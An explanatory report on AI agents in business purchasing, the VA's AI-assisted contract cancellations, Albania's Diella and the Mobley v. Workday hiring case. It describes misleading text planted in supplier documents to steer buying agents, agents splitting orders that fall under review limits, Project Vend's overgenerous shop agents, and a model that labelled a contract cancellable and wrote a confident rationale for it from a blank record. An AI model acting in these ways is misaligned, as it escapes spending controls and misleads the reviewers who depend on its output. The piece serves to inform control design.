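A human approver can't look closely at every payment. The average batch contained 171 payments worth $1.4 million in total, so an approver who spends 15 minutes on a batch that size has about five seconds for each payment. She would do better to look at the largest payments, payments to suppliers with new bank accounts, and any amounts far above last month's. This combines prior approval of the batch with exception review of the individual payments.

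Coupa says the agent saved Depot Connect 42 hours of analysts' time, or about a minute per payment. In its first release, Coupa says one company saved $2,000 in staff costs for $27 in AI charges. This is probably the same calculation, though that release places the saving in a single week. Either way, $2,000 is 0.01% of the $20.1 million in payments. One wrong payment of average size, about $8,400, would cost the firm about four times that saving if it could not recover the money. Neither release includes the number of wrong payments the agent made or the number the clerks used to make, and without both figures, readers cannot tell whether the agent saved the firm money.

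### Limits that the agent cannot change

An instruction such as "spend no more than $5,000" is text that a model reads along with other text, such as product descriptions and emails. Models usually follow such instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told seven models to choose a product within a budget. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in 4% of trials and the other six never did. But with about 100 trials per model, a model that never failed could have a true failure rate of up to 3%. At a firm that makes 2,000 purchases a year, a 3% rate would mean 60 failures.

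When the limit is in the payment system, a separate program compares each payment with it and refuses any that exceed it, whatever the agent has read or concluded. A prepaid card with $500 on it has the same effect. Both work only if the agent cannot raise the limit or use another means of payment.

Since December 2025, AWS has let administrators require a purchase order before anyone subscribes to a product on Marketplace (AWS, 2025). AWS says elsewhere that this ensures each subscription has an authorised budget. The control fails if the agent can issue its own purchase orders. Shao does not report whether Marketplace itself blocks a purchase that exceeds the new agents' budget or relies on the agent to stay within it. A company could find out by telling its agent to overspend in a test account.

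Separation of duties means that whoever orders goods can neither confirm their delivery nor pay for them. The firm would then pay for goods that never came only if two people colluded or both made a mistake. A firm can apply the same rule to software by giving each step to a different agent with its own login, so that no single agent can complete a purchase. However, separate logins don't make the agents' judgements independent. If two checkers each miss 5% of bad invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same invoices, and the rate would then stay close to 5%.

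This matters for Coupa's customers because Coupa also sells an agent that approves or rejects invoices by comparing them with their attachments, so a firm could have one agent check the invoices and another prepare the payments. A warehouse worker who counts boxes, or a program that compares two numbers, would add more protection than a second copy of the same model.

### One invoice through the three-way match

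Suppose an agent orders 40 monitors at $180 each. The warehouse receives 38, but the supplier bills for 40 and charges $185 for each. (The figures are invented.)

| Document | Quantity | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 40 | $180 | $7,200 |
| Delivery record | 38 | none | none |
| Invoice | 40 | $185 | $7,400 |

The firm owes 38 × $180 = $6,840, which is $560 less than the invoice. The matching program, which needs no AI, finds that neither the quantity nor the price matches, so it holds the payment and sends the case to a person, who can ask the supplier for the two missing monitors or a corrected invoice.

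Firms often allow small differences so that nobody has to investigate each one. With a tolerance of 3%, the program would accept the price of $185, which is 2.8% too high, and hold the invoice only because of the quantity. If the supplier then corrects only the quantity, the new invoice for 38 × $185 = $7,030 passes and the firm overpays by $190. A supplier that did this on $1 million of orders a year would collect almost $28,000 extra. No single invoice would look suspicious, but a sampling audit that added up the differences by supplier would show that they always favoured the supplier.

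The match is weaker for software because there is no physical delivery to check. If the agent buys 50 licences and only 30 employees need one, the supplier's records will show 50 active licences and the invoice will charge for 50. The firm has to supply its own evidence of delivery, such as the number of employees who signed in last month.

### Small orders that add up

A limit on each order does not cap total spending. Suppose orders above $5,000 go to a person for review and the firm wants 100 monitors at $180 each. A single order for $18,000 would go to a buyer. Four orders for 25 monitors cost $4,500 each, so all four pass without review, and each will later pass the three-way match as well. The agent might split the purchase without intending to evade the limit, for example by placing one order for each of four teams or by trying a smaller order after the system refuses the large one.

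A running total solves most of this. If the firm also requires a person's approval once orders from one supplier exceed $10,000 in 30 days, the first two $4,500 orders pass, but the third waits for approval because it would bring the total to $13,500. The agent could still spread its orders over several suppliers, so the firm also needs a running total for the whole budget. That total has to include all its agents' orders, because five agents with separate $10,000 limits can spend $50,000.

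Prices that depend on use cause a similar problem. An agent might subscribe to a data service that charges two cents per query and nothing in advance, so the order is worth $0. At 1,000 queries a day the service costs $20 a day, but if a fault makes the agent send 100,000, it costs $2,000. In Network World's *AWS targets AI cost concerns with new Marketplace Insights tool*, the analyst Pareekh Jain describes cases in which automated workflows unexpectedly multiplied paid calls and finance chiefs then froze AI budgets. The firm needs a limit on accumulated charges that cuts off the service or alerts someone when it is reached.

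### How agents choose between products

An agent can stay within every limit and still buy the wrong product. Allouah and colleagues studied how agents choose products in a mock online shop that showed eight products on a page, in categories from staplers to washing machines. They shuffled the products between trials and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how each affected the agent's choice.

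In the simplest test, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Picking at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7% of trials and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o missed it in 25.8% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. Sometimes a model identified the lower price but treated it as a display error. These mistakes cost little. GPT-4.1's miss rate, for example, would raise average spending by less than 0.1%.

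The position of a product on the page had a much larger effect. Allouah and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each feature, a number that measures how strongly it raises or lowers the chance of selection. From these they worked out how much more a product in the top row could cost than the same product in the bottom row and still be equally likely to sell:

price factor = exp(top-row coefficient ÷ size of the price coefficient).

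For Claude Sonnet 4 this factor is exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623) = 2.13, so the model would be as likely to pick a $100 product in the bottom row as the same product at $213 in the top row. The factor is 1.91 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are rough because the experiment rarely changed a price that much; about two-thirds of the altered prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original. Still, a buyer has no reason to pay extra for a place in the top row.

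Telling the models to ignore position barely helped, and position still affected their choices when they were given a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made them more sensitive to price. A firm could have its purchasing program ask the agent to choose three times, shuffling the list each time. If the agent picks three different products, either the products are about equally good or the agent can't tell them apart, and a person should then make the decision if the purchase is expensive.

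Labels also affected the agents' choices. When the shop marked a product "Overall Pick", its chance of selection rose from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% chance to between 8% and 9%. A shop can therefore considerably influence what agents buy. Amazon is in a similar position because Marketplace recommends software to the agents that shop there, though the experiment used consumer goods and an invented shop.

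Sellers could also gain from rewording titles honestly. Another AI model rewrote one product's title using only real features, and the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the cases. One mouse pad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer.

### Fewer options, better purchases

Allouah and colleagues put all the information on one page. In a real market, an agent also has to find suppliers and ask them for offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents could search among 300 businesses, mostly to order from restaurants or hire contractors. The result for a customer was

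utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If those items usually cost $20, a suitable order at $18 yields $40 − $18 = $22. An unsuitable order at $15 yields −$15, although it is cheaper.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better with more. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

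They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and almost never choosing the third. If the offers are equally good, taking the first saves time. But suppliers that expect agents to behave this way have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

Ordinary purchasing rules address both problems. A list of approved suppliers gives the agent fewer options to search, and a program that rejects any order without three quotes makes the agent wait for all three. The agent may still favour the first quote, so the program should present all three together and in random order.

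### What changed with newer models

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in a later poster with the same title as their 2025 study. They found that mistakes on simple tasks with one clearly best product had become rarer, but the effects of position remained and still differed between providers and between versions of the same model.

Upgrading the model can therefore change what a company buys even when the products and prices stay the same. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing site's summary of the research, one fitness watch went from 45% of purchases with Claude Sonnet 4 to 77% with Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. The starting figures match those in the 2025 study, but the later ones are second-hand. A firm could guard against such shifts by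 repeating a fixed set of test purchases before it accepts a new model.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) also measures a marketing cue's influence by the price premium it can offset. It finds that agents respond to some cues and not others, and that models partly share this pattern. The results do not support a single ranking of models by susceptibility, so a company can't solve the problem by choosing the least susceptible model.

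### Project Vend: an agent that ran a shop

In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees talked it into discounts, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

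For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent better records of what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Anthropic thought the procedures were among the most useful changes.

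Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, to keep the first one disciplined. The second agent approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, which may be why they shared a tendency to be too generous. A program that blocked any sale below cost would have been simpler and stricter.

Some mistakes had nothing to do with the amount of money. The agents were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A list of permitted products and contract types would have stopped such a contract, even one small enough to fall within a spending limit.

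### Misleading text in suppliers' documents

Agents have to read suppliers' documents, which can contain misleading text. Bansal and colleagues tested several kinds of misleading text in business descriptions. The stronger models mostly resisted it, though not all of them were immune. Some older and smaller models gave the dishonest business many more orders.

A company can't rely on spotting every such text, so it should limit what an agent can do after reading one. The agent that reads a supplier's documents should not be able to release payments or change the supplier's bank details. The payment system should take the account number from a record that someone has verified, not from the latest invoice. A misled agent might then recommend a poor product, but it could not send money to a new account by itself.

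### Who is bound by the agent's contract

On Marketplace, software can now act for both sides of a sale. Yanchyshyn told George that sellers can set pricing rules from which AWS automatically generates private offers, and the buyer's agent can accept an offer without asking anyone. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to cover an ordinary ordering program as well as an AI model.

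The contract binds the company that uses the agent, since software can't owe money. If a company tells its agent to spend no more than $5,000 and the agent accepts a $9,000 offer, the company will probably have to pay, because the supplier had no way of knowing about the limit. This is another reason to put the limit in a system that can block the order before the supplier receives it.

The Act gives some relief for mistakes, but mainly to people. If an employee types 400 instead of 40 on a supplier's automated order page, and the page gives her no chance to correct it, she can undo the order. To do so, she must tell the supplier promptly, return the goods or follow its instructions for them, and not have benefited from them. When the buyer's agent orders 400, no individual has made the error, so this rule doesn't apply. The firm has to rely on the contract's terms or the general law of mistake.

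UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, addressed automated contracts in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional rule bars the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

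Under that rule, a supplier that has never sold a small firm more than 60 monitors should probably question an order for 4,000. The supplier would have no reason to question an order for 60 when the firm needed 40, and the firm would have to keep the extra monitors or negotiate a return. Most purchasing errors are probably more like the second example. Depending on their contract, the firm may have a claim against the vendor that supplied the agent, but Yanchyshyn considers the limits the buyer's responsibility. A firm that lets agents buy alone can reduce its risk by restricting them to monthly subscriptions and suppliers that accept returns.

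## Cancelling and awarding public contracts: the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Albania

When a government department cancels the wrong contract, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, whereas a company whose agent buys too many software licences loses its own money. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million veterans and relies on contractors for work ranging from medical research to equipment repairs. In 2025 it used a language model to help choose which contracts to cancel.

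The fullest account comes from ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, brought in Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, to work on the VA's contracts. He had founded a small e-commerce company but had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of his script the next day, using an AI model to help write it.

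Lavingia told ProPublica that people could not have reviewed so many contracts by hand in 30 days. Reading the VA's roughly 76,000 contracts at 20 minutes each would take about 25,300 hours, or a month's work for about 145 people. The department had nearly 500,000 employees, including the staff who managed these contracts and knew what they were for, so a review by hand was at least conceivable. The VA was still reviewing its contracts in June, so the deadline also proved flexible.

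### How the script judged a contract

Lavingia's script scored contracts and produced a list, but did not cancel any itself. It sent each contract to one of OpenAI's models twice. The model first extracted facts such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancellable. He instructed the model to spare work that directly supported patient care, and to flag work several layers removed from care, work that VA staff could do themselves, and diversity programmes.

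On both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, a few pages. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. The opening pages of a contract contain little more than a summary, so the model often had to guess what the contractor did.

The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure. An ordinary program could have looked up the correct values in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the errors.

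Mistakes in the second pass are harder to spot because they are matters of judgement. The model flagged several contracts for internet service on the grounds that internet access is not closely tied to clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. It flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy to bring in-house, although the VA had a hiring freeze. The model had no information about medical care, management or the staff available. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that deciding what staff could take over requires a sophisticated understanding of all three.

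Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing early results, but ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought one clarification probably followed a DOGE colleague's complaint that the script was not aggressive enough. Correcting only the missed cancellations makes a tool flag more contracts of every kind, including the ones a hospital needs.

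### A contract for ceiling lifts

One of the flagged contracts covered maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use these lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves. The contract described them as critical safety devices that must be maintained and inspected.

The model's first pass found none of this and returned "not found" for every field. The second pass then had to apply the test of direct patient care without any information about the contract. Finding no evidence of essential medical procedures or clinical support, the model assumed that the contract was for administrative services and labelled it munchable.

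The instructions had in effect made cancellation the default when information was missing. One line of ordinary code could have sent every contract with blank fields to a person. The model's explanation could also mislead reviewers, because it reads like a finding about the contract but is a guess based on a blank record.

ProPublica does not report whether the VA cancelled the lift contract, but it identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA later ended. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was with Columbia University for analyzing blood samples. This overlap does not prove that the label caused the cancellations, since officials may have chosen some of the same contracts for other reasons.

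### Did anyone really review the list?

Lavingia says that the VA ended no contract "without human review." He gave employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and others decided what to cancel. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said that senior leaders, contracting officials and the experts responsible for the contracts reviewed them carefully.

It is unclear from the numbers whether this is true. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600. Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655, according to ProPublica. If all of these came from Lavingia's list, the reviewers rejected about two-thirds of the model's recommendations, which would be good evidence that they exercised judgement. But DOGE was already picking contracts to cancel before he arrived, so many of the 655 may not have come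 from his list. The VA could resolve this by publishing which flagged contracts it kept.

The most specific evidence about the review dates from before the AI analysis. VA employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to defend contracts DOGE picked early in 2025, and one recalled having just a few hours. According to an internal email from that period, staff had to explain why a contract was essential in one sentence of no more than 255 characters. The email shows that the department had recently run a similar review under this limit, but not that anyone reviewed Lavingia's list that way. Nobody has shown whether the procedure changed afterwards.

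A limit of 255 characters leaves room for a simple defence, such as "Maintains and inspects the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Without inspections a lift could fail and drop a patient." That example takes about 130 characters, which leaves little space to explain who would do the inspections if the contract ended, how long a replacement would take to find or what it would cost. The published part of the email gives no reason for the proposed cancellation, so staff had to guess which objection to answer. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision, so they had no way to know whether that person had read their defence.

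The list was short enough to review more slowly. At an hour per contract, about a dozen people could have reviewed all 2,000 in a month. The department could also have tested its reviewers by adding 20 contracts that it knew to be essential. Saving 19 of them would have shown that the review was working, while saving only 8, a catch rate of 40%, would have meant that most of the model's mistakes were probably getting through. More time would not remove automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments with recruiters, but a reviewer with a few minutes and no access to the full contract can do little except accept the model's label.

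### Senators, the inspector general and a court

Lavingia told ProPublica he was sure mistakes had been made, partly for lack of time and proper tools, and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He published a version of the code in late March so that others could use and improve it and the public could see how the VA was thinking about cuts. The department called its review a "commonsense precedent". Kasperowicz said the cancellations would not harm veterans and would free billions of dollars for their care.

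Publishing the code helped outsiders understand the process, but the department has been much less open about the results. In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King and Representative Mark Takano complained that its lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and full of errors. At a forum they held, Benjamin Ambrose, whose contract was cancelled, said he had worked on fixing faults between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits, and that nobody was left to do it. His account shows how much a single cancellation can matter, but not whether the AI tool had flagged his contract.

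Blumenthal and King then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported. In their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, they wrote that the use of AI had cut out meaningful input from career experts. They also said the VA had provided no evidence of contingency planning, although Kasperowicz had said the department would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings on the contract review. A later report from that office criticised the VA for giving clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, according to FedScoop, but that report concerned different software.

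A court has ruled on a similar DOGE project. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, ended more than 1,400 grants, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, explains that DOGE staff had given ChatGPT brief descriptions of grants and relied heavily on its reasons for linking them to diversity, equity and inclusion. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unconstitutional. She found that they discriminated based on viewpoint and that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, according to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026).

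Those grounds would presumably have applied even if a person had read every grant file in full. The ruling therefore does not establish that an agency breaks the law by using a language model to sort its contracts. The finding on viewpoint is also hard to apply to the VA, where the script flagged very few contracts for diversity. The finding on authority is more relevant, because a reviewer's signature may not help an agency if someone without legal power made the actual choice, and the VA's own staff could not tell who was making the decisions.

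### The anti-corruption case for Diella

The VA's defenders said that human review made the tool safe. In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted AI in public procurement because it would reduce human involvement. In September 2025 he presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. According to Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale*, he expected 95% of procurement to go through AI. Officials would no longer intervene in evaluating bids, except to give a final signature.

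His reasoning deserves serious attention because an official who scores bids may take a bribe, give in to a threat or favour a relative. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports Rama's claim that Diella would be immune to all three. If bidders are bribing the reviewer, another review by the same official does not help. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, also thinks the idea is worth exploring if it helps Albania meet the European Union's demands on corruption. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, which quotes him, adds that standard automated processes could limit patronage.

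The argument is strongest for scoring bids. Suppose an official wants her cousin to win a contract to resurface a road. If she scores the bids herself, she can give his work plan 19 points out of 20 and a cheaper rival's plan 11. Software that scores every plan by the same published criteria would remove that opportunity.

But she could write the tender so that bidders must own an asphalt plant within 20 kilometres, which only her cousin does. The software would then correctly exclude the cheaper bids and give him the contract. Or he could win honestly with a low price, and she could approve generous extra payments once work began. To catch these schemes, a government could use software that searches hundreds of tenders for requirements that only one firm meets, or flags contracts whose cost keeps rising after the award, and this software would not need the power to award contracts.

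Automation also gives power to whoever controls the system. Someone who can change the scoring instructions can distort every tender, not just those a single corrupt evaluator would handle. In Albania, the agency that created Diella was itself under investigation for rigged tenders, the investigative network OCCRP reported, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*. An investigation does not establish guilt. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public funds. Even if that charge proves false, independent auditors would need access to the system's instructions and a record of every change to them.

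### What Diella decides, and who answers for it

As of November 2026, Diella does not appear to have awarded any public contracts. In March, NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reported that Rama wanted the AI reform of procurement finished in 2027. In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he said experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and the government was ready to start building the system. He also said ministries no longer ran tenders. A central purchasing body, other agencies and local governments now handle them.

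In November the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing, in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella would keep a file on each business so that firms would not have to collect the same papers for every bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes work on the wider system as only beginning. The tasks planned for AI are useful but much smaller than deciding who wins, and they are easier to check, since a firm can see whether its own file is correct.

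Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers. Responsibility for what officials do through AI stays with the body or official that has the legal power to do it.

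According to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, the court found that it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had raised, so it did not decide whether a virtual minister is constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted to decide the substance of the case and argued that a minister must be a real person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions.

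The majority also set out conditions for public bodies that use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against discrimination and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. AHC and SCIDEV's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), a paper from two Albanian organisations, found that Albania's rules at the time offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and set up no mechanism for oversight or accountability.

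On this reading, an official who signs an award is responsible for it even if software scored every bid. This is a problem for Rama's original plan, in which a person would do little more than sign. An official who hasn't seen the bids can't explain the result, and if she signs every award she is sent, she won't catch mistakes. But if she can freely overrule the software, she regains the discretion the plan was supposed to remove. A reasonable compromise would let her stop an award only if she gave written reasons that the bidders and an auditor could read.

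### Why a losing bidder is owed reasons

A buyer at a private company may choose a supplier because she trusts him or likes his manner. If she pays too much, the company's owners bear the loss and can replace her. A public official spends money that taxpayers were required to pay. The state may also be the main potential customer for a firm that builds roads or makes hospital equipment, so an unfair exclusion can put the firm out of business. Public buyers therefore generally have to treat bidders equally, give reasons for an award and let the losers challenge it.

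These duties depend on one another. A losing bidder can't tell whether the buyer treated her equally unless she knows why she lost, and the reasons are of little use to her if nobody can change the result. The Constitutional Court of Albania applied similar reasoning in a case about doctors who needed permission to work in private clinics. Its *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions September October 2025* (2026) explains that the procedure lacked the necessary safeguards because the authority did not have to give reasons and the doctors had no effective remedy.

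In a hypothetical tender for hospital beds, price counts for 60 points, delivery for 20 and the service plan for 20. The lowest price gets the full 60 points, and a higher price gets 60 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price.

| Bidder | Price | Price points | Delivery | Service plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $500,000 | 55.2 | 18 | 17 | 90.2 |
| Firm B | $460,000 | 60.0 | 14 | 15 | 89.0 |

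Firm A wins by 1.2 points, and the hospital pays $40,000 more than Firm B asked. Firm B can check the price points with a calculator, and the delivery points too if they follow a published formula. It can't check the service plan score this way because that score involves judgement. If Firm A's plan had received 15 points instead of 17, Firm B would have won.

If a language model gave those scores, its explanation should cite the passages in each bid that earned or lost points, so that Firm B can check them. A fluent explanation is not enough, since the VA's tool produced one for a contract it had found nothing about. The buyer should also keep the instructions, the model version and the text the model received, so that someone can repeat the evaluation. If Firm A's plan gets 17 points on one run and 14 on the next, a lead of 1.2 points means very little, and a person should compare the two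 plans.

Equal treatment also requires that the model read every bid in full. With the VA's cut-off of 10,000 characters, a firm that put its service plan on page 30 would lose to one that put it on page 2. The order of the bids could also affect the result, as the order of products did for the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested, so the buyer should score the bids again in a different order.

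Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama announced a second AI system for procurement and said that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand. Whether this helps losing bidders will depend on when they get access and who can overturn an award. European Union rules generally make public buyers wait at least ten days between announcing a large award and signing the contract, so that bidders have time to challenge it. A bidder who finds an error a year later may get compensation, but another firm will already have done the work.

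Losing bidders are better able to challenge an automated decision than most people harmed by one, because they know they lost and often have enough money at stake to justify hiring a lawyer. The VA's contractors had weaker grounds for a challenge, because most federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. Some messaged Lavingia privately on social media to find out why their contracts had been cut. Patients on a ward with ceiling lifts would normally have no right to challenge the cancellation of the lifts' maintenance, so the department needs to ask the ward's staff before it cancels.

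## Screening job applicants: Mobley v. Workday

A rejected job applicant often doesn't know whether a person read her application or how software scored it. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023 because he believed that its AI was rejecting his applications. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), which cites Reuters, his lawsuit is the first to broadly challenge the algorithms used in AI screening. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence the two sides must share. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

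### From application to score

Employers use Workday's software to collect and track job applications. They can also turn on AI features, three of which are at issue in the lawsuit. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in an application, then compares them. It labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it can't score the application, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. These descriptions of Spotlight and Fetch come from Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small site's summary of Workday's latest court filings.

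What happens next depends on the employer. A recruiter might read every application whatever its label, or start with the "strong" matches and stop when she has enough people to interview. Automatic rejection does not require AI. A form might ask whether the applicant has a forklift licence and reject everyone who answers no.

Lin distinguished tools that apply an employer's own criteria from tools that help choose the candidates. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, nobody would blame the company that made the spreadsheet. She wrote that Workday would be in the same position if its software only applied criteria the employer had selected. Mobley alleges that Workday's AI also recommends some applicants over others.

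More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for personnel, payroll or purchasing, but Workday says that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. The governments of Baltimore City and Baltimore County both use Workday without its AI screening, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

### More than 100 rejections

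Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He lost an IT job around 2017, then applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which convinced him that no human was reading his applications.

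A computer probably sent an email at that hour, but that doesn't mean AI made the decision. A recruiter might have rejected Mobley on Friday afternoon and let the system send the email overnight, or Mobley might have failed a fixed requirement. The number of rejections is also weak evidence by itself. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to an offer, about 13% of people would get no offer from 100 applications. Mobley seems to recognise this, saying of his suspicions, "I'm smelling the smoke, not necessarily seeing the fire."

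### The 2024 ruling: an agent but not an employment agency

US discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was none of these and asked Judge Lin to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion asks whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true, as the lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

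Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. She wrote that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions" to someone else, as quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

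### Who can join, and under which laws

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". They have to opt in, unlike members of most class actions. The standard at this stage is low, and the only immediate effect is that the court can have notices sent to people who may want to join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. By October 2026 more than 15,000 had joined.

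Courts disagree about whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin ruled in March 2026 that it does, but two federal appeals courts have held that it does not (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday take the question to her region's appeals court before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court later agrees with Workday, the federal age claim could fail regardless of the evidence about Workday's software.

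On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designed and ran its screening from its California headquarters. If so, the law would be regulating conduct inside California.

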